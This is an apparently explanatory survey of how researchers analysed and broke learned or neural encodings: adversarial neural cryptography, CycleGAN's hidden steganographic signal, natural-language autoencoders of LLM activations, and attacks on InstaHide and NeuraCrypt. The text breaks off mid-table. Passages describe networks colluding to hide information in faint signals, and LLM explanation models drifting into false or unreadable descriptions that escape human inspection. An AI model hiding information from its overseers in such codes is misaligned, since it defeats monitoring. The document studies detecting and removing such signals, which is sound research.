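This is a rudimentary form of differential analysis, but it shows that Alice did not XOR the message with the key. Under XOR, flipping a key bit would have changed exactly one of the 16 output values. The outputs were also often intermediate decimals, which XOR on bits would not produce.

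Part of the spread comes from the architecture. With the window sizes Abadi and Andersen give, each number from the first layer can affect only two or three of the 16 outputs. A key bit that noticeably changes four or more outputs must therefore act through at least two first-layer numbers.

The test is little evidence of how hard the code is to break. Modesitt and colleagues cite it as evidence that the networks learned a "hard-to-invert function", but a linear code can spread a bit just as widely. In the three-bit code from the background section, flipping the first message bit changed two signal bits, and four known pairs were still enough to solve the whole code. An analyst could check whether the networks' code is linear by flipping the same bit under many messages and keys. If the output always changed by the same amounts, the code would be linear and easy to solve. If the changes varied,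 the analyst could tabulate them, as in a difference distribution table. Abadi and Andersen describe their analysis as not exhaustive and do not report this comparison.

### What randomness tests can show

Designers of conventional ciphers want ciphertexts that an attacker can't tell from random data. Zhang, James and colleagues examined the basic statistics of the 2016 scheme from this point of view in *Automatic Encryption Schemes Based on the Neural Networks* (2017). Four of them and Lu Zhou followed it with *Security analysis and new models on the intelligent symmetric key encryption* (2019).

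Analysts have several standard tests for randomness. A chi-squared test sorts values into bins and compares the counts with those expected from random data. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the observed and expected shares of values below any cutoff. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a set of tests for patterns in strings of bits, such as too many 1s or overly long runs of the same bit.

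Ciphertexts that fail a randomness test can be distinguished from random data, but they may still reveal nothing about the messages. Abadi and Andersen never trained Alice to produce random-looking output, and they point out that a ciphertext may even contain an obvious label identifying it as a ciphertext. If Alice used a perfect one-time pad but sent every 0 as 0.2 and every 1 as 0.9, her ciphertexts would fail a test for evenly spread values almost immediately, yet an eavesdropper would learn nothing about any message.

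Passing a test for random bits proves even less, because the messages in these experiments were themselves random bits. Alice would pass even if it sent them unencrypted.

A failed randomness test means more when the data being tested are supposed to be the secret. *How to Test the Randomness from the Wireless Channel for Security?* (2021) deals with devices that derive a shared key from fluctuations in a radio signal. A failed test is a reason to reject that source, because a predictable key is insecure, but a pass still doesn't guarantee that the key is unpredictable.

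A more useful test for ciphertexts is to encrypt one fixed message under thousands of random keys, do the same with another message, and check whether the two collections of ciphertexts differ. Any difference that isn't due to chance means the ciphertexts leak information about the message. With a one-time pad, the ciphertexts have the same distribution for any two messages.

Zhang and colleagues also discussed how the scheme behaves against a much stronger adversary. One simple way to strengthen Eve would be to give her part of the key. The one-time pad is again the benchmark: an eavesdropper who knows 4 of the 16 key bits can read 4 message bits and must guess the other 12, so she would get 10 right on average. A higher average against the learned code would mean that it reveals something about message bits whose key bits are still secret.

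### A stronger Eve, and weights that read as formulas

In *Learning Perfectly Secure Cryptography to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, Coutinho, de Oliveira Albuquerque and colleagues (2018) replaced Alice and Bob with a network simple enough for people to read. It turns each bit into an angle, 0 for a 0 and π (half a turn) for a 1. It then computes weighted sums of the angles and converts each sum a into an output value, (1 − cos a)/2. Two half turns make a full turn, so the bits 1 and 1 give 0, as they do under XOR. The network that learned clock addition also used angles, but nobody had built them into it.

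The weights are easy to interpret if they are whole numbers. Only bits with odd weights are included in the XOR, because an even weight adds only full turns and so doesn't affect the output. If only message bit p₀ and key bit k₅ have odd weights for the first output, that output is p₀ ⊕ k₅. Coutinho and colleagues rounded the trained weights to whole numbers, checked that Bob could still decrypt without errors, and wrote down the formulas.

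They trained this network with no Eve, with an Eve like the one from 2016, and with an Eve that mounts a chosen-plaintext attack. The number of runs that ended in a one-time pad was:

| Eve's task during training | 4-bit keys | 8-bit keys | 16-bit keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Eve | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Reconstruct the message from the ciphertext | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Tell which of two known messages Alice encrypted | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

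Without an Eve, the network often just moved the message bits around and ignored the key. With the original type of Eve, it used the key badly. One 8-bit run produced this code:

| Output | Formula |
|---|---|
| c₀ | p₀ ⊕ k₃ |
| c₁ | p₃ ⊕ k₀ |
| c₂ | p₂ ⊕ k₀ ⊕ k₃ ⊕ k₄ ⊕ k₅ ⊕ k₆ ⊕ k₇ |
| c₃ | p₁ ⊕ k₀ |
| c₄ | p₄ ⊕ k₁ |
| c₅ | p₅ ⊕ k₂ |
| c₆ | p₆ ⊕ k₂ |
| c₇ | p₇ ⊕ k₁ |

The outputs c₁ and c₃ use the same key bit, so XORing them cancels it and leaves p₁ ⊕ p₃. In the same way, c₄ ⊕ c₇ gives p₄ ⊕ p₇, and c₅ ⊕ c₆ gives p₅ ⊕ p₆. An eavesdropper therefore learns three bits of information about every 8-bit message.

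None of this improves Eve's score. If Eve can determine that p₁ and p₃ are equal but not whether they are 0 or 1, its guess gets either both right or both wrong. It averages one correct bit out of two, the same as blind guessing. Training therefore didn't penalize Alice and Bob for the leak. The 2016 experiments used the same kind of score, so even if Eve had got exactly 8 of 16 bits wrong, that would not have shown that a code was secret. Messages in English would be much more exposed than random bits, because relations between bits rule out many possible texts.

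The chosen-plaintext Eve receives two messages and one ciphertext, and has to tell which of the two Alice encrypted. Against the code above, suitable messages would be 00000000 and 01000000, which differ only in p₁. The sum c₁ ⊕ c₃ is 0 for the first and 1 for the second, so this Eve can be right every time. Coutinho and colleagues also trained it on 60 batches for every 3 that Alice and Bob received. Under this pressure, a typical 8-bit run ended with

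p₀ ⊕ k₅, p₁ ⊕ k₇, p₂ ⊕ k₁, p₃ ⊕ k₀, p₄ ⊕ k₂, p₅ ⊕ k₆, p₆ ⊕ k₃, p₇ ⊕ k₄.

Each key bit masks exactly one message bit, so the code is a one-time pad with the key in a different order. Shannon proved that a properly used pad leaks nothing about the message. The formulas therefore show that the code is secure against every eavesdropper, which failed attacks by Eve networks could not have proved, however many were trained.

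However, that conclusion applies to the rounded network and may not hold without rounding. Suppose the weight on a message bit were 1.02 and the weight on its key bit exactly 1. Without rounding, a message bit of 0 would give an output of exactly 0 or 1, while a message bit of 1 would give about 0.001 or 0.999. An eavesdropper who could read three decimals could recover the message bit without the key.

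The design also made the one-time pad easy to find, because the network could do little except XOR and Eve was built to look for XOR relations. Coutinho and colleagues say that designing a strong enough adversary is, in general, a hard open problem. They also leave open whether a network can learn to protect a long message with a short key, as practical ciphers do.

Modesitt and colleagues tried a similar change to Eve's task and had much less success. Their Eve received a message and a possible ciphertext and judged whether the two belonged together. When Alice and Bob used the 2016 architecture, Eve was right almost every time in all 100 trials. This result may overstate the leak, since Eve could have been recognizing false ciphertexts by their format. The researchers later added noise to make them look more continuous, which suggests that format was a concern.

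They then built a network that combines each message bit with the key bit in the same position. It learned XOR, or XOR with the result flipped, in only about one run in 12. More often it settled on a function such as OR, which outputs 1 if either bit is 1. OR passes the message bit through unchanged when the key bit is 0, but when the key bit is 1 the output is always 1 and Bob has to guess. Bob is right 75% of the time overall, and training can get stuck on such a function.

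### Knowing the mechanism without reading the next message

A learned one-time pad also shows that understanding a code and reading its messages are separate achievements. Take a four-bit version in which training has produced

c₀ = p₀ ⊕ k₂, c₁ = p₁ ⊕ k₀, c₂ = p₂ ⊕ k₃, c₃ = p₃ ⊕ k₁.

An analyst who can run Alice on chosen messages and keys will discover this almost immediately. With every input bit at 0, the ciphertext is 0000. Setting only k₀ to 1 gives 0100, so k₀ affects only c₁. Setting only k₁ to 1 gives 0001, and the analyst can test the remaining bits the same way. If the code is linear, nine runs yield all the formulas, and the analyst can check linearity with a few random inputs. For 16-bit messages and keys, the analyst needs 33 runs.

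Now suppose this analyst overhears real traffic and learns that the message 1011 had the ciphertext 0110. XORing the two gives 1101, and the formulas turn this into the complete key, with k₀, k₁ and k₂ equal to 1 and k₃ equal to 0. Then Alice sends 1000 under a fresh key. Every message is still possible:

| Possible message | Key (k₀k₁k₂k₃) that would give 1000 |
|---|---|
| 0000 | 0010 |
| 1011 | 0101 |
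| 1111 | 1101 |

The other 13 messages also have exactly one key each, and all keys are equally likely, so the analyst knows nothing about the new message, even with complete knowledge of the mechanism and one full key recovered.

By contrast, the Hitag2 networks from the background section predicted 98% of ciphertext bits without showing how the cipher worked. The 2016 code is closer to that case than to the learned pad. Retrained Eves recovered 62% of the message bits without a key, but the mechanism remained unknown, except that it was not XOR. An analyst of a learned encoding should therefore decide early whether the goal is to predict bits or to understand the mechanism.

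### No published break, and a possible one

Nobody appears to have published a full differential or linear break of the 2016 scheme. *Towards Neural Network-based Communication System*, by Xiong, Cai and colleagues, describes a different kind of attack, in which the attacker alters a message or its ciphertext so that a classifier at the receiving end mislabels the decoded data. This exploits the scheme's lack of any check against tampering and does not explain how the code works.

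Cryptanalysts have had little incentive to attempt a conventional break, which usually aims to recover the key, because each key here protects only one message. Gerault, in *Can AI Beat Cryptographers*, lists this unlimited supply of key material among the scheme's limitations, along with its decryption errors and the lack of a simple expression for the code. Retraining may also produce a different code, so an analyst might have to start again each time. *Transformers* (2024) presents this as an attraction of neural encryption, but retraining protects messages only while the attacker doesn't have the new weights, and relying on that secrecy goes against Kerckhoffs' principle.

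An eavesdropper who has Alice's weights may be able to break the 16-bit version by exhaustive search. There are 2³² combinations of message and key, about 4.3 billion, and a single computer can run a network this small on all of them. Alice's ciphertexts consist of 16 decimals, and two different combinations will probably seldom agree on all of them, so the eavesdropper could probably look up an intercepted ciphertext in the list of results and find both the message and the key. This would not work against a one-time pad, because each ciphertext would appear in the list once for every possible message. The retrained Eves had no access to Alice's weights and did not attempt such a search, so their errors are not evidence of whether it would work.

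Rounding each ciphertext value to a single bit would weaken this attack, because many combinations would share a ciphertext, but Bob would also have less information to decrypt from. *Transformers* still lists converting the continuous outputs to discrete values as a challenge for neural encryption, along with correcting bit errors and achieving one-time-pad encryption. Abadi and Andersen also trained networks on 64-bit messages and keys, for which a list of every message-key combination would have 2¹²⁸ entries. That rules out exhaustive search, though perhaps not a search that uses the weights to narrow the candidates.

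## An image translator that hides its input in faint noise

Abadi and Andersen's networks learned to encrypt because their loss rewarded secrecy. CycleGAN, an image translator that Jun-Yan Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2017, learned to hide information without such a reward. Hiding a message so that its existence goes unnoticed is called steganography. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017), Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler trained the translator to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back. The maps it drew contained a faint signal from which it could restore details that no street map shows.

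### Why the loss rewards hiding

CycleGAN learns from two unpaired collections of images, here about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turns photographs into maps, and another, G, turns maps into photographs. Two more networks, the discriminators, try to tell generated images from real ones, and F and G do worse on their loss when the discriminators succeed. This pushes F to draw something that looks like a map, but not necessarily a map of the right place. With no correct map to compare against, Zhu's team added a *cycle-consistency loss*:

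loss = average of |G(F(x)) − x| + average of |F(G(y)) − y|

Here x is a photograph, y is a map, and the bars stand for the total difference over all pixels. If F drew the wrong streets, G should be unable to recover the original photograph.

Many photographs correspond to the same map. Suppose half of all roofs are white (255) and half are black (0), and maps show both in the same gray. Any single shade G outputs for a roof will be off by 127.5 levels per pixel on average. If F draws white roofs one level lighter than black ones, G can distinguish them and its error drops to zero. The discriminator is unlikely to reject a map over a difference of one level in 256, especially as it is never given the true map of the same place.

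A color image of 256 by 256 pixels has plenty of room for such a signal. It has 196,608 values, and one bit in each makes about 24 kilobytes, probably enough for a decent JPEG of the photograph. Training also develops F and G together, because corrections for a bad reconstruction pass through G back to F. F learns which small changes G responds to, and G becomes more responsive to them. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) classes the result as collusion.

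### Dots on a white roof

Chu and colleagues noticed the signal because one reconstruction was more accurate than the map should have allowed. The original photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map showed solid gray there, but the reconstruction reproduced the dots exactly. The same thing happened with nearly every photograph they tried, and with other datasets.

They then applied adaptive histogram equalization, which exaggerates contrast around each pixel. This revealed a fine texture in parts of the generated map that had looked empty, while a real map treated the same way had no such texture. The test works as a distinguisher, although they judged the result by eye and gave no error rate.

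Unlike most codebreakers, the researchers already had a working decoder, G, but they couldn't explain how the code worked.

### Adding noise

To find out where in the map the information was, Chu and colleagues damaged the map and measured how much the reconstruction changed:

V = average of |G(F(x) + z) − G(F(x))|

Each value of V is an average over 50 photographs. The noise z varied in amplitude and in how far it was smoothed across neighboring pixels. With unsmoothed noise, V was close to its maximum at an amplitude of 3/256, or three brightness levels, which is too little for a person to notice. V fell to its minimum when the smoothing scale reached 2. Noise that changed gradually across the image therefore did little harm, but noise that changed from pixel to pixel ruined the reconstruction. Ordinary JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, also ruined it.

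A high V alone doesn't show that the fine detail carried the photograph, because V would also be high if G overreacted to any slight change in the map. The dots on the roof make the evidence much more convincing, because they had to come from something in the map and were not part of its visible content.

### Adding a tree

The next experiment is differential analysis with subtraction in place of XOR. Chu and colleagues made two edited copies of a photograph x, adding a tree to a grass field in one place in x′ and in another place in x″. They ran all three images through F and computed the differences Δ′ = F(x′) − F(x) and Δ″ = F(x″) − F(x). Then they added both differences to the original map F(x) and decoded the result. The reconstruction contained both trees and no unexpected artifacts, though F had never processed a photograph with both. Scaling either difference changed the output roughly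 in proportion.

Near this photograph, then, differences add up as they do in the three-bit code from the background section. The three-bit code's differences hold for every message, but when Chu and colleagues added Δ′ to the map of an entirely different photograph, a tree did not always appear, and sometimes artifacts did. Almost any smooth function is approximately linear over small enough steps, so the successful addition is weak evidence that the code is simple. The signal for a tree seems to depend on what surrounds it, so an analyst could not rely on a codebook compiled from one photograph to read another.

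Δ′ also extended far beyond the tree, which surprised Chu and colleagues. Part of this spread may be unrelated to the code. The standard CycleGAN generator rescales its activations using averages over the whole image, so a local edit can shift values slightly everywhere.

### A map that decodes to any photograph

The last experiment needed white-box access. Chu and colleagues took an arbitrary map and a target photograph x*, and used gradient descent to adjust the map's pixels in small steps until G turned the map into x*. For virtually any starting map, a change too faint to see was enough. Machine-learning researchers call an input an *adversarial example* if it has been changed slightly to make a network produce an output of the attacker's choice.

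Chu and colleagues argue that CycleGAN's training amounts to the same search, with F learning to produce adversarial maps for G. Their better evidence is that the necessary change became smaller during training, so G was becoming easier to control with faint signals. The existence of these maps is not strong evidence, because tiny changes also fool ordinary image classifiers, which aren't trained to decode another network's output. The experiment also shows that a photograph decoded from a map may not be the one the map was made from, since anyone with G's weights can hide a different one in it.

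Chu and colleagues learned roughly how strong the signal was, that it was mostly in the fine detail, and that it added up locally. They had no readable rule, like the XOR formulas Coutinho and colleagues extracted from their networks, for working out from the pixel values in a gray patch that the roof had dots.

### Measuring the signal

Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, directly estimated how much a reconstruction relies on hidden information. Their networks translated video game frames into label maps, in which each color stands for a class such as road or tree. They replaced each pixel's color in a generated label map with the nearest class color, which removes faint variations, and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. For plain CycleGAN, it rose by 27.4. In one example, CycleGAN labeled a car as part building and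 part tree but still reconstructed the car perfectly.

They tried two defenses. Adding noise to the label map during training cut the rise to 9.2. Adding a second discriminator, which takes an image and its reconstruction together and predicts which is fake, cut it to 11.4, though road markings still got through. Label accuracy barely improved, from 22.6% to 24.0% with noise and 23.7% with the extra discriminator, compared with 40.4% for a network trained on matched pairs. So hiding probably explains only a small part of CycleGAN's mistakes on this task.

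A low score on this measure doesn't rule out hidden information, however. UNIT, another translator, scored 6.4, but it labeled only 7.5% correctly and was nearly as sensitive to noise as CycleGAN.

Bashkirova and colleagues also report that a translator hid its input in a task that did not require it. They translated images of one computer-generated actor into images of another, with the same actions, backgrounds and lighting, so each image had one natural counterpart. Training with noise reduced the network's noise sensitivity from 6.5 to 1.1 and its translation error from 32.5 to 22.2. This evidence is only indirect, but if they are right, a mismatch between the two kinds of image is not the only cause of hiding. A faint copy of the input may be easier to learn than a proper translation.

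### Removing it

In *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing* (2021), flipping, rotating or recoloring the intermediate image did not stop the model from hiding information in it, presumably because these operations move or rescale the signal without erasing much of it. Adding noise does erase the signal and helped somewhat, but the edited faces lost their fine detail.

Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Focus on Content not Noise*, targeted the frequencies where Chu and colleagues had found the signal. They used CycleGAN to turn drawn masks of cell nuclei into synthetic microscope images. In a severe case, the image showed a single nucleus, yet the second generator recovered the whole mask almost perfectly. Such mismatches are harmful because the images and masks are used to train a program that finds nuclei in real images.

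As a remedy, they deleted the highest 50% of spatial frequencies from the generated image before the network reconstructed the mask. They compared this with using a denoising network and with adding noise. The table gives the F1 score, which accounts for both missed nuclei and false alarms, on the more varied of their two datasets. The strict criterion requires a detected nucleus to overlap the true one more closely.

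| Treatment during training | F1, loose criterion | F1, strict criterion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 43.3% |
| Deleting high frequencies | 74.0% | 67.4% |
| Denoising network | 74.7% | 62.4% |
| Added noise | 50.3% | 44.5% |

Utz and colleagues found no hidden signal after deleting the high frequencies, but some remained after denoising. Adding noise also removed the signal, but it made training unstable, and scores varied by more than 35 points across three repetitions. The result with deleted frequencies gives good causal support to the 2017 noise test. The network could have moved its code to lower frequencies, but the discriminator would have been more likely to detect it there.

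*StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the hidden information a separate channel. In one of its tasks, the maps have printed place names, which aerial photographs lack. A small added network marks the parts of the map's internal representation that have no counterpart in a photograph. These parts bypass the generated photograph and go directly to the network that redraws the map, while noise of amplitude 0.01 destroys any code in the pixels. In a similar task with brain scans, the share of pixels showing nonexistent tumors fell from 21.9 to 1.1 per 10,000.

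This comes closer than the other remedies to revealing what CycleGAN needs to hide, because people can look at the marked regions. The regions are a rough guide, though, since in the version Wu and colleagues used, they covered 81% of the place-name pixels, but only about 26% of the marked area was place names.

### Reconstruction objectives in 2025 and 2026

Designers still use the cycle-consistency loss. *CycleDiff* (2025) applies it to diffusion models, a newer type of image generator, and adds a second loss because the first alone did not preserve all texture and structure.

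Networks trained to hide images on purpose tend to favor similar frequencies. *Your Secrets Are Showing* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 11 models trained to hide one picture inside another, and most put the secret in middle and high frequencies. A decoder trained with only one of these models could partly recover secrets hidden by the other ten. Given the decoder's output as a search query, a vision model ranked the correct secret first in 0.6% to 65% of cases, depending on which model had hidden it. When Liu and colleagues scrambled the hidden signal's spatial arrangement but kept the strength of each frequency, many of the same parts of the decoder still responded. The exact mechanism is unknown, and CycleGAN was not among the 11 models, but separately trained networks can evidently arrive at related codes, which gives an analyst a starting point.

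The same incentive exists in a tool for reading language models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. They point out that this objective doesn't require the text to be readable or related to the activation's content. To keep it readable, they first train both models on ordinary summaries and then penalize drift. When they reworded descriptions without changing the meaning, a counterpart to adding noise to the maps, reconstruction did not collapse.

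A later experiment, *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, started one such pair of models from sensible descriptions and another from deliberately false ones. The pairs reconstructed the activations almost equally well, accounting for 70% and 68% of the variation. Yet 99.3% of the second pair's claims were implausible. Even in the first pair, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the final stage of training.

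The false claims may form a code, varying with the input in a pattern that the second model has learned to decode. A simpler explanation is that the second model relies mostly on the last word of the input, which the descriptions usually quote correctly. A pair trained only on the paragraph about that word still reached 67%. Earlier ablations also support this explanation, since deleting that paragraph ruined reconstruction, while deleting the other two had little effect. However, those ablations used ordinarily trained pairs, and a pair that started from false statements may depend more on the rest of its text.

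## Private image encodings broken from their outputs

Hospitals hold X-rays that would help outsiders train diagnostic models, but privacy law limits what they may release. Some researchers have proposed that a hospital publish an encoded version of each image, garbled enough to protect the patient but still usable for training a network. Published attacks have completely broken two of these schemes, InstaHide and NeuraCrypt.

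People designed every step of InstaHide, and NeuraCrypt is a neural network with random, untrained weights, so neither is a learned encoding. Both are still closely related to learned encodings, because NeuraCrypt computes as a trained network does and both produce codes for networks to learn from. The breaks show what an analyst can get out of such codes.

### How InstaHide encodes an image

Huang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *InstaHide*, started from Mixup, a training technique that blends several images, and their labels, into one. They centered pixel values on zero, so a pixel can be positive or negative. In the strongest version, the owner encodes a private image in three steps:

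1. Pick a second private image and four images from a large public collection.
2. Blend the six, using random weights that add up to 1.
3. Flip the sign of each pixel with probability one half.

The owner publishes the result with a blend of the two private images' labels, such as 0.3 cat and 0.2 dog. The owner encodes each image again for every pass through the training data, making fresh random choices each time. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the encoding reduced a classifier's accuracy from 94.8% to 89.8%.

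The case for security rested partly on the roughly 10¹⁴ combinations an attacker would have to try, given ten million public images and two of them in each blend. But Huang and colleagues had themselves shown that ten million tests are enough if the owner leaves out the sign flips, which were supposed to prevent this shortcut. The attacker can then test each public image separately by multiplying it with the blend pixel by pixel and adding up the products. The total is near zero for an unrelated image and clearly larger for one used in the blend.

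Huang and colleagues also compared the pixel statistics of encodings of ten different images and could hardly tell them apart. This comparison has the same weakness as the randomness tests on Alice's ciphertexts, because each statistic can look the same for every image while a combination of many pixels still identifies the image.

### Removing the signs, sorting and solving

In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) broke the scheme in three stages. Their main target was a challenge the designers had published, with 5,000 encodings of 100 private images. Each encoding contains two private images, so each private image appears in about 100 encodings.

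The first stage takes the absolute value of every pixel. This discards only the signs, which contain no information about the image because they were flipped at random. Huang and colleagues had noted in a footnote that flipping signs at random amounts to keeping only absolute values.

The second stage identifies which encodings share a private image. Because the encoding method is public, Carlini and colleagues could encode their own images and train a network on pairs of encodings, knowing whether each pair shared an image. The network classified 91% of new pairs correctly, and they ran it on every pair in the challenge in ten minutes.

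An accuracy of 91% is not enough on its own. Each encoding shares a private image with roughly 200 others and shares none with about 4,800. If the network is equally accurate on both kinds of pair, it finds about 180 true partners and about 430 false ones. But the encodings of one image all resemble each other, while false partners mostly resemble only one or two members of the group. Carlini and colleagues therefore built groups by repeatedly adding the encoding most similar to all the current members. A second network, which compared an encoding with four members of a group at once, was right 96% of the time. A standard optimization method then assigned every encoding to exactly two groups.

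The third stage solves for the pixels. The blended labels reveal the weights of the private images, except when both images have the same label, in which case the attackers assumed equal weights. Ignoring the public images, suppose one pixel is 0.6 in the first private image and −0.2 in the second. An equal blend gives 0.2, and a blend of 60% of the first and 40% of the second gives 0.28. The attacker knows the weights and the absolute values of both blends but not their signs, so there are four possible pairs of equations to solve. Two of them give pixels with absolute values of 2.2 and 2.6, outside the allowed range of −1 to 1. The other two give the true pixel values and their negatives.

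The real system has 5,000 equations and 100 unknown private pixels for each pixel position. The public images act as noise, and the attack uses gradient descent to find the private images that minimize the error in the equations. Carlini and colleagues then corrected the colors with a tiny network trained on their own reconstructions.

They recovered all 100 images in under an hour, and the copies looked nearly identical to the originals. To check this without the originals, which the designers had not released, they found a second attack. InstaHide's software drew its random choices from a generator with only 2³² possible starting values. Trying them all took 120 hours of processor time, or a little over an hour on 100 cores, and revealed every sign flip and every pairing. This is ordinary key recovery by exhaustive search, and a better generator would prevent it. It also shows that flipping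 signs in this software gave less protection than publishing absolute values, which would have removed the signs permanently.

### InstaHide's two security settings

InstaHide's designers had suggested blending more images as one of two ways to make it more secure. Carlini and colleagues found that this helps the attacker, because the sum of many public images behaves more like the simple noise assumed in the third stage.

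The other is to publish fewer encodings of each image. *InstaHide's Sample Complexity When Mixing Two Private Images* (2020) cites an algorithm for idealized random images that needs on the order of n^(4/3) encodings to recover one of n private images. For 100 images that is about 460, ignoring constant factors, and the challenge published 5,000, more than ten times as many. Carlini and colleagues also attacked single encodings by training a network to restore the signs, then finding the public images most similar to the blend and subtracting them. With one private and three public images per blend, they identified all three public images in 69% of cases. This attack requires the public collection, which the challenge did not include.

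Huang and colleagues had also tried a sign-restoring network, on blends of six images. It corrected only about half of the flipped signs, which they judged too few for further attacks. The successful attack on the challenge did not restore the signs. As with tree parity machines, the failure of one trained attacker was weak evidence that others would fail.

Huang and colleagues replied that the main attack's running time grows with the cube of the dataset's size. They also argued that in the more typical use, several owners train a model together and an attacker sees only the resulting model updates, not the encoded images. Both limits are real, but in the second case the protection would come from withholding the encodings.

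*A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation* (2021) attacks a version of InstaHide in which the owner also alters the private images before blending them. It notes that the last stage of the original attack can produce images with obvious color shifts, or even unrecognizable ones, and proposes a different way of combining the encodings.

### NeuraCrypt's secret network

*NeuraCrypt* (Yala, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues, 2021) uses the weights of a neural network as a long-lived key. A hospital draws the weights at random, keeps them secret, and passes every X-ray through the network. It publishes the outputs with the unencoded diagnoses.

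The network cuts a 256-by-256-pixel X-ray into 256 square patches and uses the same layers to turn each patch into 2,048 numbers. Before the last layer, it adds a secret vector that depends on the patch's position. Finally, it shuffles the patches into a new random order for each image.

Encoding the images barely affected learning. Yala and colleagues measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Models trained on one hospital's data averaged 80% whether the images were raw or encoded. When two hospitals with different secret networks pooled their encodings, the models reached 82%.

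The designers tested NeuraCrypt with an attack that trains a copy of the network until its outputs have the same overall distribution as the real ones. The attack worked against a simple linear encoder, but against NeuraCrypt the copy's error was more than four times the error from always predicting the average encoding.

### Matching 14,643 X-rays to their encodings

The designers also published a matching challenge. The attacker receives a set of X-rays and their encodings in random order, and must match them. The attacker knows the architecture and how the owner draws the weights, but not the weights. This is slightly less information than in a known-plaintext attack, because the attacker has all the plaintexts and ciphertexts but no confirmed pair. Random guessing gets one match right on average, however large the set.

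In *NeuraCrypt is not private*, Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021) matched all 14,643 images correctly in under six hours on one machine. They developed the attack on ordinary photographs, where it also made no errors, even with a network about twice as deep as recommended.

The attack starts with single patches. Carlini and colleagues generated many random networks of their own, encoded patches with them, and trained a pair of networks to judge whether an encoded patch came from a given original patch. The pair received only summary statistics of each patch, such as the mean and variance of its numbers. It was right up to 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing, even though the attackers did not know the secret weights.

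A single random layer illustrates why such crude statistics can survive a secret network. Each output is a sum of the pixels multiplied by random weights. If the weights come from a bell curve with variance 1, the variance of the outputs is close to the sum of the squared pixels, whatever the weights are. With 2,048 outputs, the estimate is typically off by about 3%. Later layers weaken this relation, but some of it evidently remains. Differential cryptanalysis likewise relies on a quantity that the key leaves unchanged.

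The remaining steps turn this faint signal into a complete break:

1. **Compare whole images.** For each X-ray and each encoding, find the pairing of their patches with the best total score. This tells related from unrelated images with over 95% accuracy. With 10,000 candidates, however, even a test that is 99% accurate produces about 100 false matches for every true one, so the first overall matching is only about 2% correct.
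2. **Undo the shuffling.** Two encoded patches from the same position contain the same secret position vector, which makes them resemble each other. The attacker can use this to put the patches of all encodings into one common order.
3. **Find out what that order is.** The attacker looks for the arrangement of positions that best fits the rough matching from the first step. Wrong matches favor no particular arrangement, while the few correct ones all favor the same one.
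4. **Match again.** With the positions known, the comparison of images becomes much more accurate. Repeating the last two steps solved the challenge.
5. **Recover the network.** The attacker trains a copy on the matched pairs. One pair supplies about half a million numbers and the network has roughly 30 million weights, so about 60 correct pairs determine it.

The challenge did not require the last step, but an attacker who has the network can also match images that the hospital encodes later. No single observation was reliable, as in Heys's linear attack on the toy cipher, but the attack worked because the errors were in different directions.

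### Why the ideal version is secure

Yala and colleagues proved security only for an idealized scheme. Suppose only five X-rays are possible, where A and B show a disease and C, D and E do not. The secret key shuffles the diseased X-rays among themselves and the healthy ones among themselves, so there are 2 × 6 = 12 possible keys. An observer who sees the encoding "D, healthy" can conclude only that the original was C, D or E, which was already clear from the label. A model can learn from the encodings as easily as from the originals, because the published images are genuine X-rays with correct labels.

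If the key could shuffle all five X-rays freely, the scheme would still hide the originals, but a diseased X-ray might turn into a healthy-looking one, and nobody could learn to diagnose from the result. The shuffle therefore has to map each X-ray to one with the same label. To build it, the owner must know the correct label of every possible X-ray, and would then not need a trained model.

Carlini and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable. Any encoder that hides everything except the label and always outputs an image with that same label already contains a nearly perfect diagnostic method, which anyone can extract with two labeled images. Encoding one healthy X-ray under many keys produces a varied collection of healthy X-rays, and encoding one diseased X-ray produces a varied collection of diseased ones. Anyone can then train a classifier on the two collections and diagnose a new X-ray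 by encoding it under many keys and taking a majority vote of the classifier's answers. If the classifier is even somewhat better than chance, enough votes make the diagnosis almost perfect.

The real NeuraCrypt encodes X-rays without using their labels. Diseased and healthy X-rays must remain distinguishable, but the network has no information about which features distinguish them, so it preserves a great deal about every patch. The designers had stated clearly that their proof did not extend to the real network.

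### What counts as an attack

The designers replied that nobody had solved their main challenge, in which the attacker has the encodings and other patients' X-rays but not the originals. They argued that nobody who already has all the original X-rays would bother to attack the encodings. They attributed the failure in the matching game to ReLU, the operation between layers that sets negative numbers to zero.

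Carlini and colleagues answered that cryptographers long ago stopped assuming that attackers have only ciphertexts. A patient could obtain a known plaintext by having an X-ray taken and asking for a copy. By the count above, one X-ray supplies only about a sixtieth of the numbers needed to determine the network, so a single patient is probably not a serious threat, but a group of patients or one hospital employee might be.

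They also built a scheme that publishes each image with a long random code attached. As they read the scoring rules, this scheme would pass the designers' main challenge, since nobody can predict the code. The designers disagreed, because their rules also count recovering the original images as a solution.

I think the designers are right that the break does not cover their intended use, and Carlini and colleagues say they have no ciphertext-only attack. But a hospital can't take back data it has published. If somebody finds such an attack ten years later, it will work on every X-ray released by then.

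### Syfer, a version with trained layers

*Syfer* (Yala, Quach and colleagues, 2022) alternates random layers with trained ones, so its encoding is partly learned. The random layers are still the key. An attacking network was trained to match images with their encodings under new keys, and the trained layers were adjusted to make it fail. The trained layers also had to let a decoder trained on one fixed key restore the images, which kept them from erasing everything.

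The measure of privacy was *guesswork*, the number of guesses an attacker needs to correctly match one image with its encoding. With 10,000 images, random guessing takes about 10,000 attempts. The guesswork figures below are for encodings published without diagnoses.

| What the owner publishes | Guesswork | Average AUC of diagnostic models |
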